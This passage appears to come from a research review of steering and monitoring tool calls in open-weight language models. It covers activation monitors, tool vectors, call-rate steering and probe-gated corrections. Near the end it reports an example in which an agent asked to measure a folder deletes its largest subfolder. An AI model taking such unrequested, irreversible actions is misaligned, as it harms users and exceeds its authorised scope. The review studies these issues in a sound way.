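| Is this call wrong? | GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 75.7% |
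| Is this call wrong? | Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57.0% |
| Is this call wrong? | Qwen-7B | 74% | 83.4% |

Tatsat and Shater's monitor uses sparse autoencoder features, which a person can inspect, though probes on the raw residual stream were more accurate. When they removed ten important features, the monitor changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS. This shows which features the monitor relies on but, as they note, not what causes the model to call tools.

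The monitor seems most useful for catching missed calls. In a replay of held-out tasks, GPT-OSS made no call on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The monitor flagged 258 of these 343 steps (75%), close to the 74% it detects among all steps that require a tool. The signal therefore seems about as strong when the model fails to call as when it calls, which suggests that it reflects whether the step requires a tool more than whether the model decides to call one. The monitor also raises a false alarm on 23% of the steps that require no tool.

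On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a different benchmark, the monitor was correct on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The reported error rates imply that about 88% of those steps require a tool, so a monitor that always predicted that a tool was needed would have done as well or better.

Healy and colleagues compared their monitor with two methods that run the model three times and check whether the calls agree. These methods are about 94% to 95% accurate on all three models, and almost every call they flag is wrong. The monitor catches 53% of the wrong calls by GPT-OSS, 61% by Llama and 62% by Qwen, while the repeated runs catch about 79%, 73% and 45%. On Qwen, only about a third of the calls the monitor flags are wrong. The monitor is faster because it needs only the run that writes the call.

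## How the model chooses among tools

In the τ²-Bench conversations, Qwen3-8B had up to 43 tools to choose from, but the first-token test ended before the model named one. Wu and colleagues studied how a model chooses the name. They gave a model a list of tools and a request, and began its answer with `{{"tool": "`, so the call had already begun and only the tool's name was undecided.

### A vector for each tool

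The method needs two or three example requests per tool and no training:

1. Run the model on each example, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for `get_weather`, and record the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the tool's name.
2. Average the recordings for each tool. The result is that tool's *tool vector*.
3. To predict the tool for a new request, record the state at the same position and find the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
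4. To switch the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, add the scaled difference between their vectors at that position and let the model write the rest as usual.

With $x_{t,i}$ for the $n$ example requests of tool $t$, these steps are:

$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_{t,i}) \qquad \hat t(x) = \arg\max_t \cos\!\left(h(x), \bar h_t\right) \qquad h(x) \leftarrow h(x) + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

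Most of the tests use a strength of $\alpha = 0.7$ at the last layer. The model's choice changes abruptly as $\alpha$ increases. In a small test with looser scoring, no calls switched at 0.3 in any of the eight main models, while at least 85% switched at 0.7.

The vectors predict the tool with only moderate accuracy. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the nearest tool vector is the right one for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B, although the models write the right name about 90% of the time. A small text encoder given only the request reaches 81%, so the vectors' predictions might reflect only what the request is about.

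Another experiment shows that the state also depends on which tools are available. Wu and colleagues deleted the requested tool from the list and looked at the 35 cases, across three models, where the model named a different tool instead. The last-layer state identified the replacement in 22 cases when recorded after the deletion, but in only 7 when recorded before it.

### Switching the model to another tool

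The main test uses a list of 15 invented tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. The researchers steered the model on a request they had not used to build the vectors, and counted a success only if the model wrote the target's full name. They also tried real tools from the airline and retail parts of τ-bench (an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark) and from ToolBench (a large collection of public APIs). The table gives success rates for the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters.

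| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 70% | 47% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 70% | 77% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 57% | 47% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 60% | 57% | 27% |

Without steering, the models name the target in at most 1% of the 210 pairs. In the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B), random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs at any tested layer, so the vector's direction matters.

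The differences between models are less certain. Each tool appears in many pairs, which widens the margin of error to about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The results for real tools come from only 30 pairs each, and the test requests were also used to build the vectors. When the researchers wrote new requests for the same three models, steering succeeded on 14 to 19 of 30 airline pairs, 8 to 16 retail pairs and 6 to 10 ToolBench pairs.

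### Names that begin alike

Because steering at the last layer changes only the first output token, it can't separate tools whose names begin with the same token.

Suppose a user asks about the weather and a researcher steers the model from `get_weather` to `get_news`. Both names begin with the token "get", so the model writes "get" as it would have without steering. Because the prompt is about the weather, it then completes the name as `get_weather`.

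Four of the 15 invented tools have names that begin with "get", so switching between any two of them fails. When the request is for one of the other 11 tools, steering towards any of the four produces the same first token and then the same continuation, so at most one of the four can be reached. Each of the other 11 tools can be reached from 14 starting tools, so at most 11 × 14 + 11 = 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) can succeed. The three best models reach 161 to 163. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a different first token, successes rose from 119 to 187 in Gemma 3 4B, from 150 to 188 in Qwen3-4B and from 125 to 165 in Llama 3.1 8B.

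A score based only on the first token hides this problem. With 150 tools, that score stays at 90% or higher, but the three closely studied models write the full target name in only 20% to 25% of trials. The same gap appears on ToolBench, where the list has three APIs in each of five domains and APIs in the same domain share a first token. In these three models, steering produced the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs but the right API in only 8 to 12. A vector built from domain averages, with no information about individual APIs, succeeded on exactly the same pairs.

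Steering is less likely to switch the call when two tools are similar. On MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools, steering switched 64% to 68% of calls overall but only 47% to 57% among the most similar third of pairs. Wu and colleagues report that steering fails between tools with nearly the same meaning, because their vectors are almost parallel. Their clearest example is `send_email` and `send_message`, which never switched in 12 trials. But those names also share a first word, and steering worked in 6 of 12 trials between `search_web` and `lookup_online`, whose vectors are even closer to parallel.

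### Steering before the last layer

The next table gives the figures for the earlier comparison between the tool-vector difference and a vector built only from the output weights for the two names. The figures are successes out of 210 on the list in which every name starts with a different token.

| Model | Layer | Tool-vector difference | Same, without its output-weight part | Output weights only |
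|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, raising the tool name's score is enough to switch the model's choice in every pair of tools. In the middle layers, the state evidently contains information about the tool that later layers turn into a name. The researchers picked these layers because the tool-vector difference had its largest advantage there, but the advantage persisted on other requests.

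Real requests also differ along these directions. In Qwen3-8B, copying the whole difference between two requests' states at layer 24 closed 78% of the gap between the two tools' logits. Copying only the part along the steering direction closed 61%, and a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The model seems to use this direction, along with other information, when it chooses a tool.

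Steering at the middle layers gives less control, however, with only 38% to 65% as many successes as at the last layer. In principle, an earlier edit could still select the right tool when several names start with the same token, because the model can attend to the altered position while it writes the rest of the name. The totals for the original list do not show this effect, since they do not exceed 150 of 210 at any tested layer.

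### Tool labels in base models

A *base model* has been pretrained but hasn't had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and call tools. Wu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions on the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Model | Base: writes the right tool | Base: nearest tool vector is right | Tuned: writes the right tool | Tuned: nearest tool vector is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
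| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% | 90% | 53% |

The base models' states predict the right tool about as well as the tuned models' states, or better, even though the base models hardly ever write the tool's name. Perhaps pretraining already produces the information, and later training mainly teaches the model to turn it into a name. In support of this, steering directions align 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly with the output weights in tuned models as in base models. Tool vectors from the base or tuned version of Gemma 3 4B also keep 78% to 93% of their accuracy in the other version's middle layers.

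The text encoder's 81% is a reason for caution, because on this benchmark a "tool label" could be read from any model that represents the topic of a request, whether or not the model had connected the request with a tool. On MetaTool's similar tools, the nearest tool vector is right for 47% of requests in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 72% in the tuned version, which suggests that training also sharpens the distinctions between tools.

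The base models' low scores for writing the right tool's name also depend on the test. On the 15-tool list, with the call already open, the base version of Gemma 3 4B names the right tool for 10 of 15 requests, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B does so for 13. The base version of Qwen3-4B writes the right tool for 58% of the leaderboard requests, and for 80% when the prompt supplies the start of the JSON. Instruction tuning covers much more than tools, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of tool training.

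### Arguments after a switched name

Switching the tool name is useful only if the model also produces arguments that suit the new tool, which it sometimes does. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from the weather tool to the search tool, the model turned "What is the weather in Tokyo?" into the search query "weather in Tokyo". When they steered "Set alarm for 7am" to the directions tool, the model filled in the right parameters, but with a start and destination that weren't in the request, "current location" and "nearest hospital".

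Wu and colleagues tested whether the vector itself changes the arguments by comparing steering with typing the target tool's name into the prompt. The table shows how often the arguments fit the schema of the tool named in the column heading.

| Model | Original tool, no intervention | Target tool, name typed in | Target tool, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 27% | 23% |
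| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 53% | 43% |

The two ways of changing the name give similar results. The gap between them is larger for Llama, but it disappears on the pairs where steering switched the name. The model therefore seems to adapt the arguments because the new name is now in its output, so the vector needn't contain any information about the arguments.

The researchers also tried to change an argument directly, from Tokyo to Paris, while keeping Gemma 3 4B's choice of tool the same, but no argument changed in 30 trials. However, they intervened just before the tool's name, several tokens before the model writes the city. Intervening at the argument's own position might work.

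### Drawing attention to a tool's definition

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) switched the model's choice of tool by changing attention instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. Each attention head computes a raw score for every earlier position and converts these scores into weights the same way logits become probabilities. Chen added a constant to the scores for the tokens of one tool's definition. Adding 8 multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

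Each of three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered 300 questions from the Berkeley leaderboard. Chen scored the candidate function names by their probability, and the models chose the wrong function in 198 of the 900 cases. The table compares several methods meant to make them choose the right one.

| Intervention | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the right tool's definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
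| Vector towards the right tool in the residual stream | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Higher output score for the right name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| More attention to the definition, excluding the name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| Right tool listed first in the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Right tool listed twice in the prompt | 16.7% | 4.1% |

In 80% of its wrong choices, the model attended most to the right tool's definition, compared with 21% expected by chance. Chen concludes that the model finds the right tool but fails to use this information in its late layers. Consistent with this, adding attention helped most in the last quarter of the layers, while adding it in the first half made the right choice less likely.

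The corrections are weaker evidence for this conclusion. Every intervention in the table requires the researcher to know the right answer, and a strong enough push towards that answer could correct an error wherever it arose. Chen also points out that the two most successful methods correct largely the same cases, with an overlap of 0.87 (cases corrected by both, divided by cases corrected by either). But two unrelated methods that each corrected 90.9% of the cases would overlap by about 0.83 by chance.

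The scoring method also creates many of the errors. When the models write their calls freely, they name the right function 92.9% of the time, so at most about 64 of the 198 wrong choices would occur in ordinary generation. When Chen adds 8 to the attention scores during free generation, the accuracy of the names falls to 20%. Adding 2 works better. It corrects 67% of the wrong names and makes 4% of the right ones wrong. It doesn't improve complete calls, because the arguments are no more accurate overall. Wu and colleagues also gained control over the name but not the arguments.

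### Choosing a tool and deciding to call

The call decision and the tool choice are different variables because either can change while the other stays the same. A model can call the search tool or the weather tool, and it can have a clear best tool for a request without calling it. The interventions reflect this difference. The tool-call vector from Gong and colleagues isn't specific to one tool, while Wu and colleagues' method removes whatever all tool calls have in common. If each tool vector is a shared part $c$ plus a specific part $s_t$, the shared part cancels:

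$$\bar h_b - \bar h_a = (c + s_b) - (c + s_a) = s_b - s_a$$

The model could still compute the tool choice and the call decision together. For example, it might find the best-matching tool first and then open a call only if the match is good enough. Changing the match would then affect both.

In Qwen3-4B, the decision to call a tool and the choice of which tool may depend on different components. MLP blocks contribute about twice as much as attention heads to the model's call state. For the tool choice, replacing the attention output at the last position in layer 24 closes 41% of the gap between two tools' scores, while replacing the MLP output closes 3%. These results are hard to compare directly, because the first measures contributions along a direction before the call token, and the second measures the effect of patching inside an open call.

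A model that doesn't call a tool can instead ask a question, answer directly or decline. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models among these four actions. They tested Qwen3-8B on 87 requests where it called a tool but should have declined. Steering stopped 52 of these calls, but the model declined in only 38 of those cases and took another wrong action in the other 14. Experiments on the call decision therefore need to record what the model does instead of calling.

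A good test of whether a model decides to call a tool separately from choosing which one would run a single model on prompts with several tools and record its complete replies. If the two decisions are separate, adding the tool-call vector should make the model call more often without changing which tool it names once it starts a call. Adding the difference between two tools' vectors at the same layer and position, before the call token, should change the named tool without changing how often the model calls. Disabling the components that compute one decision should leave the other intact. If steering towards a poorly matched tool stopped the call, the decision to call would depend at least partly on the choice of tool. Gong and colleagues' multi-tool conversations would suit this test if researchers also recorded the complete calls.

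## Using these findings to control tool calls

A developer could use these findings to change how often a model calls tools, to make it call them in the right cases, or to correct the cause of a particular error. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. Suppose a model calls a tool on 50 of 100 requests, including all 30 that need one. Dropping 20 calls at random would leave 30, the right number, but on average it would remove 12 needed calls and keep 12 unneeded ones.

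### Turning the call rate up and down

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* describes a vector that changes the overall call rate. The researchers gave a model a web search tool, a calculator and a tool that runs Python code, with instructions that allowed tool use without requiring it. They then used a few thousand ordinary questions: factual questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects, arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and tasks such as sorting words and working out dates. For each question $q$, they recorded the log-probability that the reply would start with the call token:

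$$s(q) = \log P(w_{\text{call}} \mid x(q))$$

Here $x(q)$ is the full prompt. The steering vector is the average state at the prediction position for the tenth of questions with the highest scores, $H$, minus the average for the tenth with the lowest, $L$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q\in H} h_p^{(l)}(q) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L} h_p^{(l)}(q)$$

This method only needs questions on which the model's own tendency to call tools varies, whereas Gong and colleagues needed pairs of requests that differ in one verb. The researchers picked the two groups separately within each type of question, so the vector shouldn't simply distinguish trivia from arithmetic.

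They added $\alpha v$ at one layer and at every position, including the tokens of the reply as the model wrote them. This is broader than changing only the prediction position and can cause a call partway through a reply, so they generated replies and counted a call wherever the call token appeared.

The tested version of Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions without steering. Steering lowered the rate to 0% at $\alpha = -2$ and raised it to 82% at $\alpha = 2$. In four other models, one of which called a tool on 83% of questions without steering, the same procedure lowered the rate to 0% at $\alpha = -2$ and raised it to 100% at $\alpha = 2$.

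This control works only within a limited range of strengths. At a strength of 3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in the setting where it was already most likely to call a tool. In Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, some of the extra calls at high strengths named tools that don't exist. The effect of increasing the strength also depends on the layer. At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, a strength of −2 lowered the log-probability of the call token by 11.6, but −4 lowered it by only 3.9. At layer 22, which the researchers used, a stronger vector consistently had a larger effect.

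The researchers also tested six tools that they hadn't used to compute the vector, including translation, email and stock prices. At a strength of −2, the vector lowered the log-probability of a call by 20.1 to 26.8. Vectors computed from each tool's own queries and scaled to the same length lowered it by 16.6 to 23.1, and the general vector lowered it more for five of the six tools. Gong and colleagues found similar transfer for the tool-call vector. However, the researchers tested only suppression here. They also didn't compare the results with those from a random vector, so some of the drop could come from making such a large change at every position.

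The results partly support the idea that the call decision and the tool choice are separate. At a steering strength of 2, Qwen3-4B used the search tool for all its PopQA calls, the calculator for 99% of its GSM8K calls, and Python for 90% of its calls on the word and date tasks. But without steering it made no calls on PopQA or on the word and date tasks, so there was no earlier choice to compare. Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b rarely chose Python at any strength and sent most word and date tasks to the search tool or the calculator, so making these models call more often doesn't correct a poor choice of tool.

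### Setting the coordinate directly

Adding the vector moves every prompt the same distance along its direction, so the differences between prompts remain. The researchers also tried *clamping*, which gives every prompt the same coordinate $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

They expressed $c$ as a number of standard deviations from the coordinate's usual mean. The table gives call rates on 150 questions.

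| Coordinate | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5% | 37% |
| 2 below the mean | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 3% | 61% |
| 1 above the mean | 6% | 87% |
| 2 above the mean | 11% | 100% |
| 3 above the mean | 16% | 100% |
| Component deleted ($c = 0$) | 11% | 90% |

The call rate rises with the coordinate in both models, but clamping raises Qwen3-4B's rate only to 16%, while adding the vector raises it to 82%. The researchers suggest that the decision depends on the coordinate together with other information about the question, and that clamping discards some of this information. The clamping procedure may also contribute to the gap, because they calculated the mean and standard deviation at the last position of the prompt but clamped every position, including earlier ones where the coordinate may normally be quite different.

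Deleting the component sets its coordinate to zero, which is above the usual mean in both models, so both call tools more often. Zero is therefore not a neutral value, which may also explain why Gong and colleagues stopped fewer calls by deleting their direction than by subtracting the vector.

### Whether the extra calls help

With a working search tool, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 29% with no searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Combining steering with a prompt that recommends searching raised it to 58%. Across all five models, accuracy rose to 1.5–2.5 times its level without searches. That range reflects the best settings, because the comparison leaves out combinations of prompt and steering strength that added searches without improving accuracy.

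The 200 test questions came from the tenth of PopQA with the least popular subjects. A typical obscure question in PopQA asks which country the Valea Seacă River is in. Models seldom know the answers to such questions, so searching for almost all of them is a good policy. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the vector identifies which questions need a search.

A second test used 40 questions from each tenth of PopQA. Before steering, the log-probability of the call token hardly varied with popularity, but steering added calls mainly on questions about obscure subjects. This is some evidence that the extra calls are selective. However, popularity only roughly indicates what a model knows. A more direct test would check whether steering adds calls on the questions that the model answers wrongly without tools.

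The researchers also argue that the direction carries the model's information about which answers it knows. Gemma-4-E4B originally searched for 95% of obscure subjects and 69% of popular ones. After they deleted the component along the direction, the rates rose to 99% and 97%. But rates this close to 100% can't differ much. On the log-odds scale, the gap shrinks from 2.1 to 1.1, and the second figure depends on only four questions for which the model didn't search. Clamping the coordinate along the direction to a lower value, so that both rates stay well below 100%, would test the claim better.

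### Steering at headings inside the reasoning

Many agents reason in writing before they call a tool, so they don't decide at the first token. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) made the decision easy to locate by telling models to start each step with a heading such as "### Reasoning", "### Code", "### Search" or "### AskUser". A model that has just written "###" still has to choose between more reasoning and a tool, so the researchers intervened only at that marker.

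The vector for each tool is the average state at markers that introduce reasoning minus the average state at markers that introduce the tool. The markers came from 60 example solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding the vector to the state should favour reasoning over the tool. A second intervention removed the component of the state along the vector.

The experiments covered five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in three domains. In *Math*, the model can use Python code. In *Time*, it needs current information and can search the web. In *Intention*, it receives vague requests and can ask the user to clarify them, which counts as a tool call here. The table shows averages across the five models. The score for *Math* and *Time* is accuracy, and the score for *Intention* is a rating of the model's summary of what the user wants.

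| Domain | Calls per task: no steering | Vector added | Component deleted | Score: no steering | Vector added | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.65 | 0.48 | 3.25 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Time | 1.74 | 1.44 | 2.97 | 57.8 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Intention | 2.92 | 1.92 | 3.86 | 66.5 | 59.8 | 59.1 |

Adding the vector removed 82% of calls in Math but only 17% in Time. Chen and colleagues conclude that many calls in Math are redundant, while the calls in the other two domains are necessary, so suppressing them does more harm.

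Much of the harm probably has a cause other than missing calls, perhaps damage to the search queries or to the model's use of the results. In Time, accuracy falls by 12 points whether the intervention removes 17% of the calls or increases them by 70%. Mistral-Nemo made about 1.2 calls per question with and without the added vector, yet its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, so missing calls can't explain that drop.

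A control on Llama-3.1-8B shows that a lower call rate can be misleading. The researchers replaced the headings with JSON and computed a new vector from examples in that format. Adding it to JSON replies reduced calls by 73%, but accuracy fell from 33% to 1% because many replies were malformed. The vector from the original headings removed 64% of calls in the JSON format but left accuracy almost unchanged. It also removed 70% of calls when they renamed "### Code" to "### Action_B", so it does more than block the word "Code". These controls cover one model and one domain.

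### Control without a clean direction

Chen and colleagues found that the angles between the vector and the states before tool headings varied widely, with two peaks. This doesn't fit a simple scale from tool use to reasoning, on which those states would all point away from the vector. States before reasoning headings were nearly perpendicular to the vector. In Llama-3.1-70B, most states before tool headings were nearly perpendicular too, although adding the vector greatly reduced tool use.

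Deleting the component along the vector led to more tool calls, which is also puzzling. The component tends to be negative before tool headings, so setting it to zero should, if anything, make those states more like reasoning. Each altered step changes the steps that follow, which makes the two results difficult to compare, and the researchers leave the question open.

One experiment compared several directions in Llama-3.1-70B, all scaled to the same length, on 200 Math questions. The AUC measures how well each direction distinguishes headings for code from headings for reasoning.

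| Direction | AUC | Calls per question after steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.945 | 0.24 | 69.5% |
| Probe | 1.000 | 1.24 | 69.5% |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.68 | 74.0% |

The probe distinguishes the headings perfectly, but steering along its direction leaves five times as many calls as steering along the average difference. Developers should therefore choose a steering direction by testing its effect on calls rather than by its classification accuracy.

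Chen and colleagues also emphasise how little the vectors for different tools share, but the overlap is well above chance. When they selected the largest tenth of each vector's coordinates, 4% to 7% of all the selected coordinates were common to the three tools, compared with about 0.4% expected from three random selections. Part of the overlap may come from the method, since each vector includes an average reasoning state. The vectors probably also mix the call decision with the tool choice, because the model makes both when it picks a heading. This may be why they look more specific to each tool than the general vector from *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, which came from a mixture of questions for three tools.

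### Calling, asking and abstaining

Cai and colleagues tested whether steering helps models call tools when they should. Their benchmark, RealControlBench, has three kinds of tool-use case. For example, if a user asks to set the volume to 70 and a volume tool is available, the model should call it. If the user only asks to adjust the volume, the model should ask for a value. If there is no volume tool, the model should say that it can't do the task. In the last two cases, a second message supplies the missing value or tool, and the model should then make the call.

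The single-turn track has 200 cases of each kind, adapted from When2Call. A first decision counts as correct only if the reply is also coherent and any call uses a valid tool name and arguments. A follow-up counts only if both the first decision and the later call are correct. The multi-turn track has 600 longer conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard. The model's calls run in a simulated environment, and a conversation counts only if all of it succeeds.

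The researchers computed the steering vectors from 8,100 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request with the same tools, but only one took the target action. The researchers compared several ways of turning these pairs into an intervention, including the average difference, probe weights and changes to selected attention heads. The main alternative to steering was an instruction describing the target behaviour. For each figure, the table uses the best steering method.

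| Model | Method | First decision correct | Follow-up correct | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No steering | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Best steering | 42.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best steering | 29.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
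| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 38.7% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 65.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Best steering | 46.3% | 26.5% | 1.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, steering does about as well as the instruction on the first decision but worse on the follow-up. One likely reason is that a vector that encourages the model to ask a question stays active after the user has answered, when the model should call the tool. On the other two models, the instruction is clearly better on both decisions.

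Steering has the higher success rate in the multi-turn track for all three models, but the margin is only six of the 600 conversations for Qwen3-8B and one for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger margin of 14 conversations, though it still fails 93% of the 600. The comparison also favours steering because it uses the best of five or six steering methods.

These figures are much lower than the 100% control that Gong and colleagues achieved on their coding pairs, partly because their test measured whether a call token appeared, which is easier than producing the right action with valid arguments. The benchmark also seems to match each vector to the correct action, for example by applying the vector for asking when the model should ask. A deployed system wouldn't have this information. However, a wider search might improve the results, because the researchers tried only three layers and five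 strengths for most of the vectors.

A fixed vector can't determine which action to take without some signal from the request. Sun and colleagues' Probe and Prefill method uses a probe to get such a signal.

### When a correction counts as a repair

Li and Li also use a probe to decide when to intervene. The probe looks for signs of a particular error, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. If it finds them, the software runs the prompt again and adds a vector meant to correct that error. The researchers then record where every affected decision ends up:

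$$\text{Target-hit rate} = \frac{A}{A+O} \qquad \text{Overall damage} = \frac{B}{|C|} \qquad \text{Damage where applied} = \frac{B}{|C_{\text{exp}}|}$$

$A$ is the number of errors that became the right action, and $O$ is the number that became a different wrong action. $C$ is the set of decisions that were right before the intervention, $C_{\text{exp}}$ is the subset to which the software applied the vector, and $B$ is the number of those that became wrong.

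The results for Phi-3.5-mini show why the separate counts matter. The software applied a vector to 200 errors and 93 correct decisions. It corrected 107 of the errors, turned 46 into other errors and left 47 unchanged. It also spoiled 52 of the correct decisions, more than half, so the net gain was 55. Requiring the probe to be more confident didn't help. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the vector spoiled more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

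Li and Li illustrate this with three requests for which steering replaces a call to `search_flights` with a question to the user. The question is right if the user hasn't given a departure city. If the user wants a flight's status and no tool can provide it, the question is a new error, because the model should decline. If the request was already complete, the call was correct and the question is needless.

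Before the main tests, the researchers fixed ten conditions for calling a correction a repair. Among other things, the confidence interval for the target-hit rate had to lie above 50%, overall damage could not exceed 5%, and the vector had to outperform random vectors of the same length. The table adds two other models to the Qwen3-8B result given earlier. In every error, the model called a tool when it should have declined.

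| Model | Errors | Corrected | Changed to another error | Target-hit rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 73% | Passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 58% | Not passed |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 63% | Not passed |

The fitted vector did better than all 59 random vectors in each of the three models. But Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because their results were too uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval for the target-hit rate is 60% to 85%.

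The passing result for Qwen3-8B covers one type of error on one benchmark. The vector made none of the 211 correct decisions wrong, but the software applied it to only six of them. With so few cases, the vector could still make up to 39% of the correct decisions it is applied to wrong. Showing that this rate is below 5% would require applying the vector to at least 59 correct decisions without making any of them wrong.

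Four other models were tested earlier without these formal conditions, and in two of them some random vectors worked at least as well as the fitted vector. Mistral-7B gained 12 correct decisions from the fitted vector and an average of 29 from random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, as many as five of 20 random vectors matched the fitted one. Qwen2.5-7B gained 79 correct decisions from the fitted vector, but it also gained an average of 25 from random ones. When a model makes many errors of the same kind, almost any disturbance can correct some of them.

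A repair in Li and Li's sense also doesn't have to correct the cause of the error. On Qwen3-8B, they compared steering with changing the output scores of the possible actions. Steering corrected 38 errors and turned 14 into other errors, while changing the scores corrected 37 and turned 21 into other errors. The differences were not statistically significant. Changing the output scores can't correct anything earlier in the model, so a similar result from steering is not evidence that steering corrected an earlier cause. Liu and colleagues' rebalancing of attention pathways comes closer to acting on a cause, because scaling those pathways changes how often matching parameters mislead the model.

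### Limits on practical use

Customers who use a closed model through an API usually can't steer it, because they can't access its activations. The company that runs the model could do the same experiments. These four studies of control use only open-weight models, so they give no direct evidence about how well these interventions work in closed frontier models.

Prompting is easier and often works as well or better, so any steering method should be compared with it. A useful test would also include requests the model already handles correctly, random vectors of the same length, complete replies and the results of the tool calls. It would need to be repeated for each model and format. For models that reason before replying, *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* had to bypass the reasoning to measure the decision, while Chen and colleagues depended on fixed headings.

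A vector that induces needed tool calls can also induce unneeded ones. At a strength of 2, four of the five models in the call-rate experiments called a tool on every question, including questions they could probably answer without one. Unneeded calls do little harm when the tool is a calculator, but they are a bigger problem when it sends emails, which can't be taken back. An agent with both tools would need a way to encourage calculator calls without encouraging emails, which a general call vector doesn't provide.

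A lower call rate doesn't make the remaining calls authorised, either. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a user asks how much disk space a folder takes up, and the agent measures it and then deletes the largest subfolder. The agent needs a command-line tool to measure the folder and has permission to use it for that, but the deletion exceeds what the user asked for. The same researchers collected 1,974 commands that three models wrote for harmless tasks, and human experts labelled six of them unsafe. Halving the number of commands might remove three of those six, or none.

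A model that makes no calls on 600 test questions could still have a true call rate of about 0.5%, which would mean about 50 calls in 10,000 similar requests. A developer who needs to prevent a particular action can do so more reliably in the software that runs the calls, for example by withholding the tool, restricting its arguments or asking the user to confirm, because these safeguards work regardless of how the model arrived at the call.
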